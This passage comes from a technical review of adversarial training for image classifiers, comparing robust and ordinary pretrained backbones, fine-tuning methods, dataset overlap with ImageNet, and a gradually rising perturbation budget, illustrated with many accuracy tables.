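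The strength of the attack in the first stage hardly affected robust accuracy after the second stage, which was 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5% with one, two and three steps. Going from one step to three in the second stage raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5%. The ablation doesn't include a first stage with no attack, which would measure the gain from robust pretraining, or a run without the first stage.

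A rough comparison with Singh and colleagues suggests that the first-stage attack may not have added much. If a small image counts as a quarter of a large one, AdvXL's ViT-B needed the equivalent of 180 full-sized passes per training image, against 150 for Singh and colleagues' 50-epoch ViT-B. AdvXL's model scored 52.5% under PGD, and Singh and colleagues' scored 50.0% under AutoAttack, which usually gives lower scores than PGD. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists another robust ViT-B at 52.2% under PGD and 49.7% under AutoAttack. If AdvXL's score fell by a similar amount, the two models would be about equally robust. However, Singh and colleagues' count leaves out the standard pretraining, while AdvXL's includes all training.

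### Scaling up to a billion images

The first stage used little compute so that much larger runs would be feasible. Web images have captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL trains the network to match each attacked image with its caption. A text encoder from earlier standard training, with its weights fixed, turns the captions into features.

| Network | Largest training set | Images seen in first stage | Relative computation | PGD accuracy |
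|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 256 million | 1 | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 256 million | 3.4 | 54.7% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k | 256 million | 3.4 | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 6.8 | 58.3% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 18 | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 77 | 68.2% |

The counts of images seen include repeats. The second and third rows differ only in the dataset, and the larger dataset added 1.4 points with no extra training. Singh and colleagues had gained nothing from using the same ImageNet-21k images in standard pretraining. The networks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits Carmon and colleagues' result on CIFAR-10, where extra images improved robustness only when training included an attack.

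The largest model, a ViT-g with about a billion weights, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack. The previous best under AutoAttack was 59.6%, from a Swin-L that Liu and others had trained. AdvXL used about 12 times as much computation as training the Swin-L did. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that using full-sized images and strong attacks throughout would have taken another 20 times as much. The 11.4-point improvement came with a larger network, about a thousand times as many images and longer training, so it can't be credited to the two-stage recipe itself.

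### Successors and the current ranking

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) extended the recipe to three stages, with larger images and more attack steps in each. They trained a CLIP-style model called ΔCLIP on DataComp-1B and tested it on ImageNet without training it on the labelled images. It scored 74.8% on clean images and 60.0% under attack at 4/255. TeCoA, a standard CLIP model with a short adversarial fine-tune on ImageNet, scored 74.9% and 42.5%. ΔCLIP is a larger network and saw far more images under attack, so the starting weights explain at most part of the difference.

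The same paper contains one direct comparison of a standard and a robust start. Wang, Xie and colleagues attached an image encoder to a language model and trained the two adversarially to answer questions about pictures. The model "completely crashed" when they used a standard CLIP encoder, but training worked and made the model more robust when they used ΔCLIP. They report this in two sentences and give no figures for the failed run, so it is unclear whether a gentler training recipe would have worked.

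*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) puts AdvXL's encoders into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Under a 4/255 attack, LLaVA's captioning score on the COCO dataset fell from 121.3 to 12.9 with a standard CLIP encoder, but only from 108.4 to 95.5 with the largest AdvXL encoder.

AdvXL's 71.0% still appears to be the highest AutoAttack accuracy on ImageNet, though the RobustBench ranking seems not to include it. When *VanillaBench* surveyed that ranking in July 2026, the ranking listed 30 ImageNet models, none newer than 2024. The top model, at 62.1%, was a Swin-L with MeanSparse, an operation that filters a trained network's features. Its score may be too high, since a stronger attack lowered another MeanSparse model's CIFAR-10 result from 75.3% to 73.1%, according to RobustBench.

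Starting weights barely affect the ranking of the models below AdvXL. Reznik and colleagues compiled AutoAttack results for 21 robust models on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. Among the Swin-L networks, Liu and others' model, trained from random weights, scored 62.3% and the MIMIR model scored 61.4%. Among the ConvNeXt-L networks, a model trained from random weights scored 60.1% and Singh and colleagues' model, which started from ordinary weights, scored 60.5%. With only 1,000 images, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

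## Robust and ordinary backbones on small target datasets, 2023 to 2024

ImageNet provides more than a million labelled images for adversarial training, but most target datasets are far smaller. Two groups found that robust backbones reached robust accuracies 6 to 14 points higher than ordinary ones after full adversarial fine-tuning on three datasets with roughly 6,000 to 28,000 training images. The gap was usually wider when most of the backbone stayed fixed. One group also reported a large improvement from training the head first, but two thirds of that improvement came from a dataset whose test images the backbone had almost certainly seen.

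### Three starting points for a ResNet-50

In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) proposed a way of fine-tuning robust backbones. (They are not the Liu, Dong and others who trained several of the ImageNet networks above.) A chart in the paper shows that a ResNet-50 is considerably less accurate under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256 (30,607 photographs in 257 classes) when it starts from an ordinary backbone instead of a robust one. The chart has no printed figures, but the paper has a table for Caltech-256 and two datasets of similar-looking animals, CUB-200 (200 kinds of bird) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds).

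The robust backbone came from adversarial training on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. Liu and colleagues then adversarially trained all the weights on each target dataset at 8/255, for 60 epochs from the pretrained backbones and 120 from random weights. These are the accuracies under ten-step PGD at 8/255:

| Start | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.78% | 3.73% | 3.59% |
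| Standard | 39.86% | 19.68% | 13.32% |
| Robust | 48.37% | 26.60% | 19.80% |
| Gain from pretraining | 8.1 points | 16.0 points | 9.7 points |
| Gain from robust pretraining | 8.5 points | 6.9 points | 6.5 points |

These gains are much larger than the variation between runs. When Liu and colleagues repeated the runs from the robust backbone three times, accuracy under AutoAttack had standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.7 points on these datasets. Starting from the robust backbone also raised clean accuracy by 11 to 18 points.

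Liu and colleagues go too far in concluding that robust pretraining is "indispensable to downstream robustness". The ordinary backbone reached between two thirds and four fifths of the robust one's accuracy, and *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* later challenged the claim by raising the perturbation budget gradually. But the choice of backbone did matter more than their proposed method, TWINS, which keeps a second set of batch normalisation statistics from pretraining. TWINS raised AutoAttack accuracy by only 1.2 points on average over plain adversarial fine-tuning.

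### Six ways to fine-tune two transformers

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) asked in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* whether parameter-efficient fine-tuning also needs a robust backbone. They compared full fine-tuning and linear probing with four methods that train an intermediate number of parameters: adapters, LoRA, ten trainable prompt vectors in every layer, and bias tuning, which changes only the constants each layer adds to its output. All four also train the head.

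The experiments used two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. The robust weights came from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), a benchmark whose networks were trained against a three-step attack at 4/255. Both the robust and the standard backbones were trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet, so extra images can't explain a difference between them. The experiments also included a CLIP ViT-B with standard training on LAION-2B.

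Hua and colleagues fine-tuned with a seven-step attack at 8/255, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 40 on Caltech-256, where they used 57 training images per class. The supplement to *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* gives these accuracies on Caltech-256 under ten-step PGD at 8/255:

| Adversarial fine-tuning | ViT-B, standard | ViT-B, CLIP | ViT-B, robust | Swin-B, standard | Swin-B, robust |
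|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 25.91% | 5.29% | 36.68% | 34.77% | 49.13% |
| Adapters | 10.94% | 6.60% | 46.51% | 10.27% | 52.73% |
| LoRA | 1.07% | 4.86% | 45.16% | 0.28% | 50.25% |
| Bias | 16.07% | 4.95% | 47.19% | 1.44% | 52.43% |
| Prompts | 9.89% | 4.86% | 46.79% | 18.36% | 53.07% |
| Linear probing | 0.50% | 0.54% | 48.22% | 0.60% | 54.47% |

Full fine-tuning did best when training started from a standard backbone, and every parameter-efficient method stayed below 20%. The order reversed with a robust backbone, where full fine-tuning did worst.

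On CIFAR-10 the differences were smaller:

| Adversarial fine-tuning | ViT-B, standard | ViT-B, CLIP | ViT-B, robust | Swin-B, standard | Swin-B, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50.45% | 45.26% | 51.62% | 51.79% | 59.12% |
| Adapters | 29.13% | 28.51% | 52.63% | 32.83% | 55.70% |
| LoRA | 47.68% | 41.01% | 56.28% | 47.67% | 56.88% |
| Bias | 31.19% | 32.06% | 52.94% | 35.02% | 56.94% |
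| Prompts | 31.40% | 24.87% | 54.25% | 35.12% | 57.38% |
| Linear probing | 0.21% | 0.00% | 35.81% | 1.62% | 37.30% |

With full fine-tuning, robust pretraining added 1.2 points for ViT-B and 7.3 for Swin-B on CIFAR-10, compared with 10.8 and 14.4 on Caltech-256. The small gain for ViT-B on CIFAR-10 fits Chen and colleagues' results on that dataset.

As expected, linear probing fails on a standard backbone. If an attack can change the features almost arbitrarily, no linear head can compensate, whatever images it is trained on. Adapters, LoRA and the other two methods can change the features, but apparently not enough to make them robust with so little data.

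The amount of adversarial training probably also matters. Forty epochs on Caltech-256 come to fewer than 600,000 attacked images, less than half of one epoch on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues' 50-epoch runs, which made standard ImageNet classifiers robust, used about 100 times as many. A robust backbone has already had most of that training during pretraining.

Some runs from standard backbones failed. With LoRA on Caltech-256, the standard Swin-B classified only 0.29% of clean images correctly, no better than guessing among 257 classes. Yet LoRA was the best parameter-efficient method on CIFAR-10, where it came within about nine points of the robust start. Near-chance accuracy on clean images suggests an optimisation problem that another learning rate might have fixed. Hua and colleagues searched over learning rates and weight decay, but they list only one chosen setting per method and dataset,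 so it isn't clear that each backbone had its own search. The gaps for full fine-tuning are better evidence because those runs learned the task.

### CLIP did not make up the difference

In Hua and colleagues' experiment, CLIP, an ordinary backbone trained on far more images, was not a good substitute for a robust one. It did worse than even the standard ImageNet backbone in nine of the twelve combinations of dataset and fine-tuning method. With full fine-tuning on Caltech-256, CLIP's robust accuracy was 5.3%, compared with 25.9% for the standard ImageNet backbone and 36.7% for the robust one.

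Some of these runs also failed. CLIP with LoRA scored 4.86% on Caltech-256 both with and without an attack, as a network would if it gave the same answer for every image. The experiment therefore shows that CLIP isn't a drop-in substitute under this recipe, but not that it can't become robust. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that a LoRA method designed for adversarial training made ordinary CLIP models significantly more robust on eight datasets while losing little clean accuracy, even with few training examples.

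### Robustness left after ordinary fine-tuning

Hua and colleagues next tried to measure how much of the final robustness came from the backbone. They fine-tuned the same robust backbone twice, once on clean images and once on attacked ones. Fine-tuning on clean images teaches no resistance to attacks, so they treat any robustness left after it as inherited from pretraining. They credit the rest to adversarial fine-tuning:

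$$\text{share from fine-tuning} = \frac{R_{\text{adversarial}} - R_{\text{ordinary}}}{R_{\text{adversarial}}}$$

For Swin-B on Caltech-256, the calculation gives these shares:

| Method | After ordinary fine-tuning | After adversarial fine-tuning | Share from adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.16% | 49.13% | 99.7% |
| Adapters | 3.90% | 52.73% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | 1.49% | 50.25% | 97.0% |
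| Bias | 0.79% | 52.43% | 98.5% |
| Prompts | 11.50% | 53.07% | 78.3% |
| Linear probing | 47.10% | 54.47% | 13.5% |

Ordinary full fine-tuning removed the robustness, as it had in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Bias tuning removed nearly as much, although it changes only a small part of the network. Linear probing leaves the features unchanged, and a head trained only on clean images still reached 47.1%.

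The shares shouldn't be taken as independent contributions, because full adversarial fine-tuning from the standard Swin-B reached only 34.8%. They also vary with the dataset and network. In linear probing, adversarially training the head accounted for 32% of the final robustness with ViT-B on Caltech-256, and over 40% with either network on CIFAR-10.

### When a fixed backbone is good enough

Linear probing can work only if the backbone's existing features suit the new task. Hua and colleagues propose checking this by comparing the clean accuracy of linear probing and full fine-tuning under ordinary training. With Swin-B on Caltech-256, linear probing was 3.3% less accurate in relative terms than full fine-tuning, and adversarial linear probing was 10.9% more robust than adversarial full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, linear probing was 8.4% less accurate, and adversarial linear probing was 36.9%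 less robust.

Across 51 models on five datasets, the two relative differences had a correlation of 0.896. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because every linear run was paired with every full run on the same dataset, so 11 runs on CIFAR-10, for example, produced 30 points. Much of the correlation may reflect differences among the five datasets.

Linear probing also had no advantage on Caltech-256 with Liu and colleagues' robust ResNet-50. They froze the backbone's weights, updated its batch normalisation statistics and adversarially trained the head. Robust accuracy was 36.2%, compared with 48.4% after full fine-tuning. Either the transformers' features transfer better, or updating the statistics disturbed the ResNet's features.

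### Training the head first

A new head normally starts from random weights, and its poor early gradients can damage the backbone during full fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues' remedy, Robust Linear Initialization (RoLI), has two stages:

1. Fix the robust backbone and adversarially train the head.
2. Keep that head, and adversarially fine-tune the whole network or the small set of weights that a parameter-efficient method trains.

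For adapters and LoRA, they set the added weights to zero at the start of the second stage, so the network initially behaves exactly as it did after linear probing. They left out the prompt method because even prompts set to zero change the output of an attention layer.

With full fine-tuning of Swin-B, RoLI raised average accuracy from 40.04% to 46.25% under PGD and from 48.3% to 57.0% under AutoAttack. PGD used a perturbation budget of 8/255 on all five datasets. AutoAttack used 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets but 4/255 on the other three, which is why some accuracies are higher under AutoAttack.

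| Dataset | PGD, random head | PGD, RoLI | Gain | AutoAttack, random head | AutoAttack, RoLI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.12% | 60.85% | 1.73 | 54.9% | 56.3% | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.62% | 37.38% | 1.76 | 31.8% | 32.7% | 0.9 |
| Caltech-256 | 49.13% | 55.42% | 6.29 | 62.6% | 70.4% | 7.8 |
| CUB-200 | 31.55% | 32.03% | 0.48 | 49.7% | 52.1% | 2.4 |
| Stanford Dogs | 24.79% | 45.57% | 20.78 | 42.5% | 73.5% | 31.0 |

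Stanford Dogs accounts for two thirds of the improvement under PGD and about 70% under AutoAttack. On the other four datasets, the average gain was 2.57 points under PGD and 3.1 under AutoAttack. For adapters, LoRA and bias tuning, RoLI's average gain under PGD was only 0.1 points excluding Stanford Dogs, and all three methods became less robust on CUB-200.

On Stanford Dogs, full fine-tuning with RoLI ended with the same accuracy that plain linear probing had already reached, 91.55% on clean images and 73.5% under AutoAttack. The backbone may hardly have moved, because the learning rate was a tenth of the one used with a random head and Hua and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on validation images. The 20.78-point gain therefore comes from not damaging the backbone.

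Caltech-256 is better evidence for the method, because full fine-tuning there raised AutoAttack accuracy 4.7 points above linear probing. Hua and colleagues also tried a version that needs less compute, training the head on clean images before full adversarial fine-tuning. This raised PGD accuracy on Caltech-256 to 52.85%, a gain more than half as large as RoLI's, but added only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10.

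Stanford Dogs also distorts the comparison between full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. With random heads, bias tuning scored an average of 3.7 points higher under PGD than full fine-tuning across the five datasets. Without Stanford Dogs, the difference is 0.1 points.

### Dog photographs from ImageNet

In *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*, Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues describe building Stanford Dogs from ImageNet images, using 100 per breed for training and the rest for testing.

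The Stanford Dogs test images overlap with the training set of the 1,000-class ImageNet. In *Attention for Fine-Grained Categorization*, Sermanet, Frome and Real (2014) removed these images from the training set before pretraining their network, and clean accuracy on Stanford Dogs was 3% lower than after pretraining on the full set. *Towards Fine-grained Visual Representations by Combining Contrastive Learning with Image Reconstruction* (2021) suggests that an ImageNet classifier beat the paper's self-supervised networks on this dataset because the classifier had already seen more dog images with their true labels.

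Hua and colleagues downloaded a finished backbone and mention no such removal. Their robust Swin-B had therefore almost certainly trained on adversarially perturbed versions of many of the test images, with the correct breed labels. This could inflate robust accuracy by more than 3 points, because networks can be far more robust on images they have trained on, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe for wide CIFAR-10 networks.

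Swin-B's accuracy on Stanford Dogs looks suspiciously high. With a fixed backbone and a new head, it reached 73.5% under AutoAttack at 4/255, whereas the benchmark's Swin-B, apparently the same network, had scored 56.2% on ImageNet's validation images at the same budget. Choosing among 120 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000, but many dog breeds look alike. Without a backbone pretrained on ImageNet with the Stanford Dogs images removed, we can't tell how much of the accuracy comes from memorized images. Memorization would most help methods that keep the backbone nearly fixed, as RoLI did on Stanford Dogs.

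The overlap also affects Liu and colleagues' result for this dataset. Their standard and robust backbones were both trained on ImageNet, but only the robust one was trained to resist attacks on those photographs. Some of its 6.5-point gain may therefore not carry over to new dog photographs.

CUB-200 has a similar problem, though its scale is unknown. Caltech warns on the dataset's official page that some of the images are also in ImageNet and that the test set may overlap with a pretrained network's training data. Caltech-256 has much less overlap. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) reports that 243 of the dataset's 30,607 images, less than 1%, were also in the ImageNet training set. That is far too few to explain gains of 8 to 14 points from robust pretraining. Caltech-256 is therefore the best of these small datasets for comparing backbones, though its photographs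 resemble ImageNet's more than those in many real target tasks would.

### Pretraining at half the budget

The robust backbones had trained at 4/255, but both groups fine-tuned them at 8/255. A fixed backbone therefore faces attacks twice as large as any it has trained on. Hua and colleagues tested Swin-B on Stanford Dogs at both budgets, always after fine-tuning at 8/255:

| Method | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
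|---|---|---|---|
| Full, random head | 24.79% | 20.1% | 42.5% |
| Adapters, random head | 42.24% | 36.3% | 68.5% |
| LoRA, random head | 39.24% | 32.4% | 63.3% |
| Bias, random head | 42.75% | 35.9% | 67.3% |
| Prompts, random head | 43.10% | 34.4% | 67.3% |
| Linear probing | 45.45% | 30.9% | 73.5% |
| Full, RoLI | 45.57% | 30.9% | 73.5% |
| LoRA, RoLI | 46.76% | 38.4% | 74.3% |

At a perturbation size of 4/255, linear probing was at least five points better than any method that started with a random head and updated the backbone. Under the same attack at 8/255, all of those methods except full fine-tuning overtook it. Hua and colleagues suggest that the backbone never learned to resist the larger attack, so its inherited robustness is no longer enough. Adapters and LoRA could learn some resistance during fine-tuning.

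This weakness did not show under ten-step PGD, where linear probing ranked first among the methods without RoLI, even at 8/255. Switching to AutoAttack at that budget lowered linear probing's accuracy by 14.6 points, compared with 4.7 to 8.7 for the other five. The PGD figures for linear probing on Caltech-256 may be too high for the same reason. Hua and colleagues tested that dataset with AutoAttack only at 4/255.

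RoLI's gain with full fine-tuning on Stanford Dogs also depends on the budget. It was 31.0 points under AutoAttack at 4/255, but 10.8 at 8/255. Using the 8/255 result for Stanford Dogs lowers the average AutoAttack gain over the five datasets from 8.7 points to 4.7.

Matching the budgets may help even when all the weights are free to change. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned robust ResNet-50 backbones on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 after pretraining at four different budgets:

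| Pretraining budget | Plain fine-tuning, AutoAttack | TWINS, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 24.76% | 25.97% |
| 2/255 | 25.79% | 26.62% |
| 4/255 | 23.47% | 26.73% |
| 8/255 | 27.71% | 28.62% |

The backbone pretrained at 8/255 did best with both methods. The dip at 4/255 is probably noise, since three runs with that backbone averaged 24.93%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. With plain fine-tuning, raising the pretraining budget from 1/255 to 4/255 therefore made little difference, while raising it to 8/255 added about three points. Liu and colleagues reused the hyperparameters they had chosen for the 4/255 backbone, so tuning each backbone separately might have changed the size of the gain. Both groups' comparisons at 8/255 may understate how much a robust backbone can help, because they started from one pretrained at only 4/255.

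## Ordinary backbones and a gradually rising perturbation budget, 2025 to 2026

Part of the advantage of robust backbones on small datasets comes from the way people fine-tune ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues called robust pretraining indispensable, but they used attacks at the full perturbation budget from the first epoch, as did Hua and colleagues. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and others let ordinary backbones learn the new task first and then raised the budget gradually. With a target budget of 4/255, this raised average robust accuracy over six ordinary backbones and five datasets from 20.6% to 36.0%. The ordinary backbones still did worse than robust ones of the same architecture in all 12 available comparisons, by 19.5 points on average.

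### What goes wrong at a fixed budget

Four of the six backbones (ViT-B, Swin-B, ConvNeXt-B and ResNet-50) had supervised pretraining on ImageNet. The other two, a ViT-B and a ConvNeXt-B, were CLIP image encoders pretrained on LAION-2B. The target datasets were Caltech-256, CUB-200, Stanford Dogs, Stanford Cars (196 car models) and FGVC-Aircraft (100 aircraft variants). Ngnawé and colleagues trained all the weights for 50 epochs against seven-step APGD and tested the final network with ten-step APGD. The robust accuracies below are from that test unless another attack is named.

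At a fixed budget of 4/255, Swin reached only 7.7% clean accuracy on Aircraft, 72 points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, and 4.8% robust accuracy. Across the five datasets, training Swin or ViT at 4/255 lowered clean accuracy by at least 10 points, and training at 1/255 still lowered it by up to 14 points.

These networks start learning late. In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch, but at a fixed 4/255, Swin began to learn Caltech-256 around epoch 10, Cars around epoch 25 and Aircraft only after epoch 30, which left little time for the rest of the task. Ngnawé and colleagues consider learning to have begun when clean validation accuracy first exceeds 5%. Across budgets from 0 to 9/255, they found that longer delays went with lower final clean accuracy. The correlation was stronger than −0.9 in nine of ten combinations of backbone and dataset and −0.86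 in the tenth.

The correlations don't prove that the delay causes the poor result, because a larger budget makes the whole task harder and could lengthen the delay and lower final accuracy separately. But *LORE*, by Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, also reports that adversarial fine-tuning of image encoders is often unstable early on and ends with worse clean accuracy.

A fixed budget works on some tasks. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, adversarially fine-tuned an ordinary ImageNet ViT-B on CIFAR-10 at a constant 8/255. The model reached 85.0% clean accuracy and 43.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and far more training images than the five small datasets.

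Ngnawé and colleagues also found that a fixed budget worked on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Swin reached 85.1% robust accuracy at a fixed 4/255 and 85.5% with their schedule. Swin had already learned those classes in pretraining, which may explain this result and why Singh and colleagues could train standard ImageNet classifiers at the full budget from the start.

The training recipe probably matters as well. At a fixed budget of 8/255, Ngnawé and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 reached 26.8% on Caltech-256, 8.3% on CUB-200 and 7.0% on Stanford Dogs, 6 to 13 points below Liu and colleagues' results at the same budget. The schedule didn't close the gap. The two groups used different training recipes and slightly different attacks, but the gaps in accuracy are large.

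One possible reason is the hyperparameter search. Ngnawé and colleagues searched for the learning rate and weight decay only at the fixed budget, then reused them with the schedule, which should favour the fixed budget. However, they allowed 30 minutes per configuration, stopped unpromising runs early, and chose settings by clean accuracy. If a network learns nothing until epoch 25 or 30, such a search has little information for comparing settings and may discard some that would have worked.

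### The schedule

The proposed remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, changes only the budget used during training. For a target budget ε, the budget at epoch t is

$$\varepsilon(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < 12 \\ \dfrac{t-12}{25}\,\varepsilon & 12 \le t < 37 \\ \varepsilon & t \ge 37 \end{cases}$$

At epoch 22, for example, the fraction is 10/25, so with a target of 4/255 the attack may change each pixel value by up to 1.6/255. The first 12 epochs are ordinary fine-tuning and need no attack, so by the K+1 rule a scheduled run with seven attack steps could take about a fifth less computation than a fixed one.

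Ngnawé and colleagues chose the schedule's two turning points using Swin on Aircraft, the worst failure. Ordinary fine-tuning in that setting reached 90% of its final validation accuracy at epoch 11, so they delayed the attack until epoch 12. With a fixed budget, learning began around epoch 37 on average, so they kept the budget below its full value until then. They used the same two epochs for every backbone and dataset.

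The table gives averages over the six backbones, in per cent.

| Dataset | Clean, fixed 4/255 | Clean, scheduled 4/255 | Robust, fixed 4/255 | Robust, scheduled 4/255 | Robust, fixed 8/255 | Robust, scheduled 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.37 | 69.23 | 3.47 | 29.82 | 1.77 | 20.52 |
| Caltech-256 | 65.42 | 81.02 | 43.00 | 48.93 | 25.67 | 33.55 |
| Cars | 25.73 | 82.43 | 14.22 | 45.33 | 2.50 | 28.45 |
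| CUB-200 | 47.24 | 77.39 | 23.56 | 34.60 | 5.26 | 17.44 |
| Stanford Dogs | 46.00 | 70.82 | 18.82 | 21.50 | 5.66 | 8.59 |

The schedule raised clean accuracy in all 60 combinations of backbone, dataset and budget. It raised robust accuracy in 21 of 30 combinations at 4/255 and 27 of 30 at 8/255. The nine exceptions at 4/255 were all on Caltech-256, CUB-200 and Stanford Dogs, where the fixed budget had worked tolerably well. The schedule lowered robust accuracy there by up to 5.3 points.

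The two CLIP backbones account for most of the average improvement. At 4/255, the schedule raised robust accuracy, averaged over the datasets, from 5.7% to 39.1% for the CLIP ViT and from 14.4% to 49.1% for the CLIP ConvNeXt. The other four backbones gained only 3 to 8 points.

This changes how we should interpret Hua and colleagues' poor results with CLIP. On Caltech-256 at 8/255, Ngnawé and colleagues got a similarly low 7.3% from the CLIP ViT with the fixed budget, but 33.7% with the schedule. The ordinary ImageNet ViT reached 26.9% with the same schedule. CLIP's features could support a fairly robust classifier, but training at the full budget from the start prevented this.

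### Why the budget has to rise gradually

The loss curves for Swin on Cars suggest why the schedule helps. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss on clean images falls quickly while the loss on attacked images rises, so accuracy and robustness conflict at first. With the budget fixed at 4/255, the loss on attacked images hardly falls for about 20 epochs, and the loss on clean images stays nearly equal to it. A network that had learned almost nothing about the task would behave this way, because its predictions would be about as bad with or without an attack.

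A scheduled run begins like ordinary fine-tuning, with a low clean loss and a high adversarial one. As the budget rises, the adversarial loss falls and the clean loss increases only slightly. By about epoch 37, the adversarial loss is comparable to the fixed run's, but the clean loss is much lower. Ngnawé and colleagues conclude that the schedule leads to a different local minimum. The curves show a different outcome, but not whether either network has reached a minimum.

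The order of the budgets matters as well as their average size. Ngnawé and colleagues also drew a random budget between 0 and ε for each epoch, which gives an average of ε/2, the same as the schedule over 50 epochs. With a maximum of 4/255, Swin reached 30.1% clean and 7.9% robust accuracy on Aircraft with random budgets, compared with 73.8% and 32.0% with the schedule. Random draws often put strong attacks in the early epochs, before the network has learned the task.

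Learning the task first isn't enough if the full attack then arrives all at once. These are results for Swin on Cars with different turning points and a target of 4/255:

| Attack starts at epoch | Full budget from epoch | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 64.2% | 29.5% |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 25 | 25 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3% | 40.3% |
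| 5 | 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| 12 | 37 | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| 12 | 50 | 84.8% | 35.8% |
| 25 | 50 | 84.3% | 24.8% |

When the budget jumped from zero to 4/255 at epoch 12 or 25, validation accuracy fell to its initial level and never recovered. The loss curves show that ordinary fine-tuning had by then made the adversarial loss very high, so the sudden full-strength attack probably produced large updates that destroyed what the network had learned. A later switch also leaves fewer epochs to recover, and the learning rate is already falling. With a gradual rise, each attack is only slightly stronger than the one the network has just trained on.

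Starting the attack at epoch 5 and reaching the full budget at epoch 25 gave 5.4 points more robust accuracy than the default schedule, but 3.6 points less clean accuracy. Robust accuracy fell when the network spent little or no time at the full budget. The best start and end epochs for the increase probably vary with the dataset, so results from the default schedule may understate how robust an ordinary backbone can become.

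Researchers had already tried raising the perturbation budget gradually when training from random weights. Ngnawé and colleagues cite two groups that did this without an attack-free phase. One found little benefit for ResNets, and the other found higher clean and robust accuracy for vision transformers. In Ngnawé and colleagues' own experiments, the ResNet-50 gained from the schedule, mostly in clean accuracy.

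### Expected robustness

Ngnawé and colleagues also proposed a single score that combines clean and robust accuracy. Expected robustness is the mean accuracy over all budgets from zero to ε:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon]} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_0^{\varepsilon} \mathrm{Acc}(e)\,de$$

where Acc(e) is the accuracy under an attack with budget e. To estimate it, they measured accuracy at every whole step of 1/255, joined the points with straight lines and divided the area underneath by ε.

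Expected robustness can reverse a ranking based on robust accuracy. With a ResNet-50 on Caltech-256, the fixed budget of 4/255 gave 67.5% clean accuracy and 40.0% robust accuracy under the full attack, while the schedule gave 76.6% and 34.7%. The schedule still had the higher expected robustness, 55.7% compared with 53.7%. It improved expected robustness in all 60 combinations of backbone, dataset and budget.

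In practice, the expected robustness score is close to a plain average of clean and robust accuracy. For the ResNet-50 runs just described, the averages are 55.6% and 53.7%, almost the same as the scores. At 4/255, every score for the six ordinary backbones is within three points of the average. So a large rise in clean accuracy can outweigh a smaller loss of robustness in the score.

Ngnawé and colleagues defend the measure as more realistic, since some inputs will be unaltered and others perturbed by varying amounts. That is reasonable for a system that is rarely attacked. But an attacker who can use the whole budget has no reason to pick a smaller one at random, so accuracy at ε is the relevant measure against such an attacker.

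### Ordinary and robust backbones compared

On Aircraft, the scheduled ordinary Swin nearly matched the clean accuracy of a robust Swin trained at a fixed budget (73.8% against 74.0%), but its robust accuracy was much lower (32.0% against 56.5%).

The robust backbones came from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, as Hua and colleagues' did. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned them on three of the five datasets, both at a fixed budget and with the schedule. These are the robust accuracies at 4/255, in per cent:

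| Dataset | Network | Standard, fixed | Standard, scheduled | Robust, fixed | Robust, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | ViT-B | 2.8 | 13.2 | 43.3 | 34.8 |
| Aircraft | Swin-B | 4.8 | 32.0 | 56.5 | 49.9 |
| Aircraft | ConvNeXt-B | 4.5 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 49.7 |
| Aircraft | ResNet-50 | 2.9 | 11.1 | 41.8 | 36.2 |
| Caltech-256 | ViT-B | 41.6 | 41.7 | 57.7 | 57.9 |
| Caltech-256 | Swin-B | 57.2 | 56.4 | 61.1 | 58.7 |
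| Caltech-256 | ConvNeXt-B | 61.5 | 61.5 | 67.1 | 66.9 |
| Caltech-256 | ResNet-50 | 40.0 | 34.7 | 48.8 | 47.6 |
| Cars | ViT-B | 4.9 | 19.1 | 49.3 | 43.4 |
| Cars | Swin-B | 29.7 | 43.2 | 60.1 | 54.2 |
| Cars | ConvNeXt-B | 43.2 | 57.7 | 68.4 | 63.9 |
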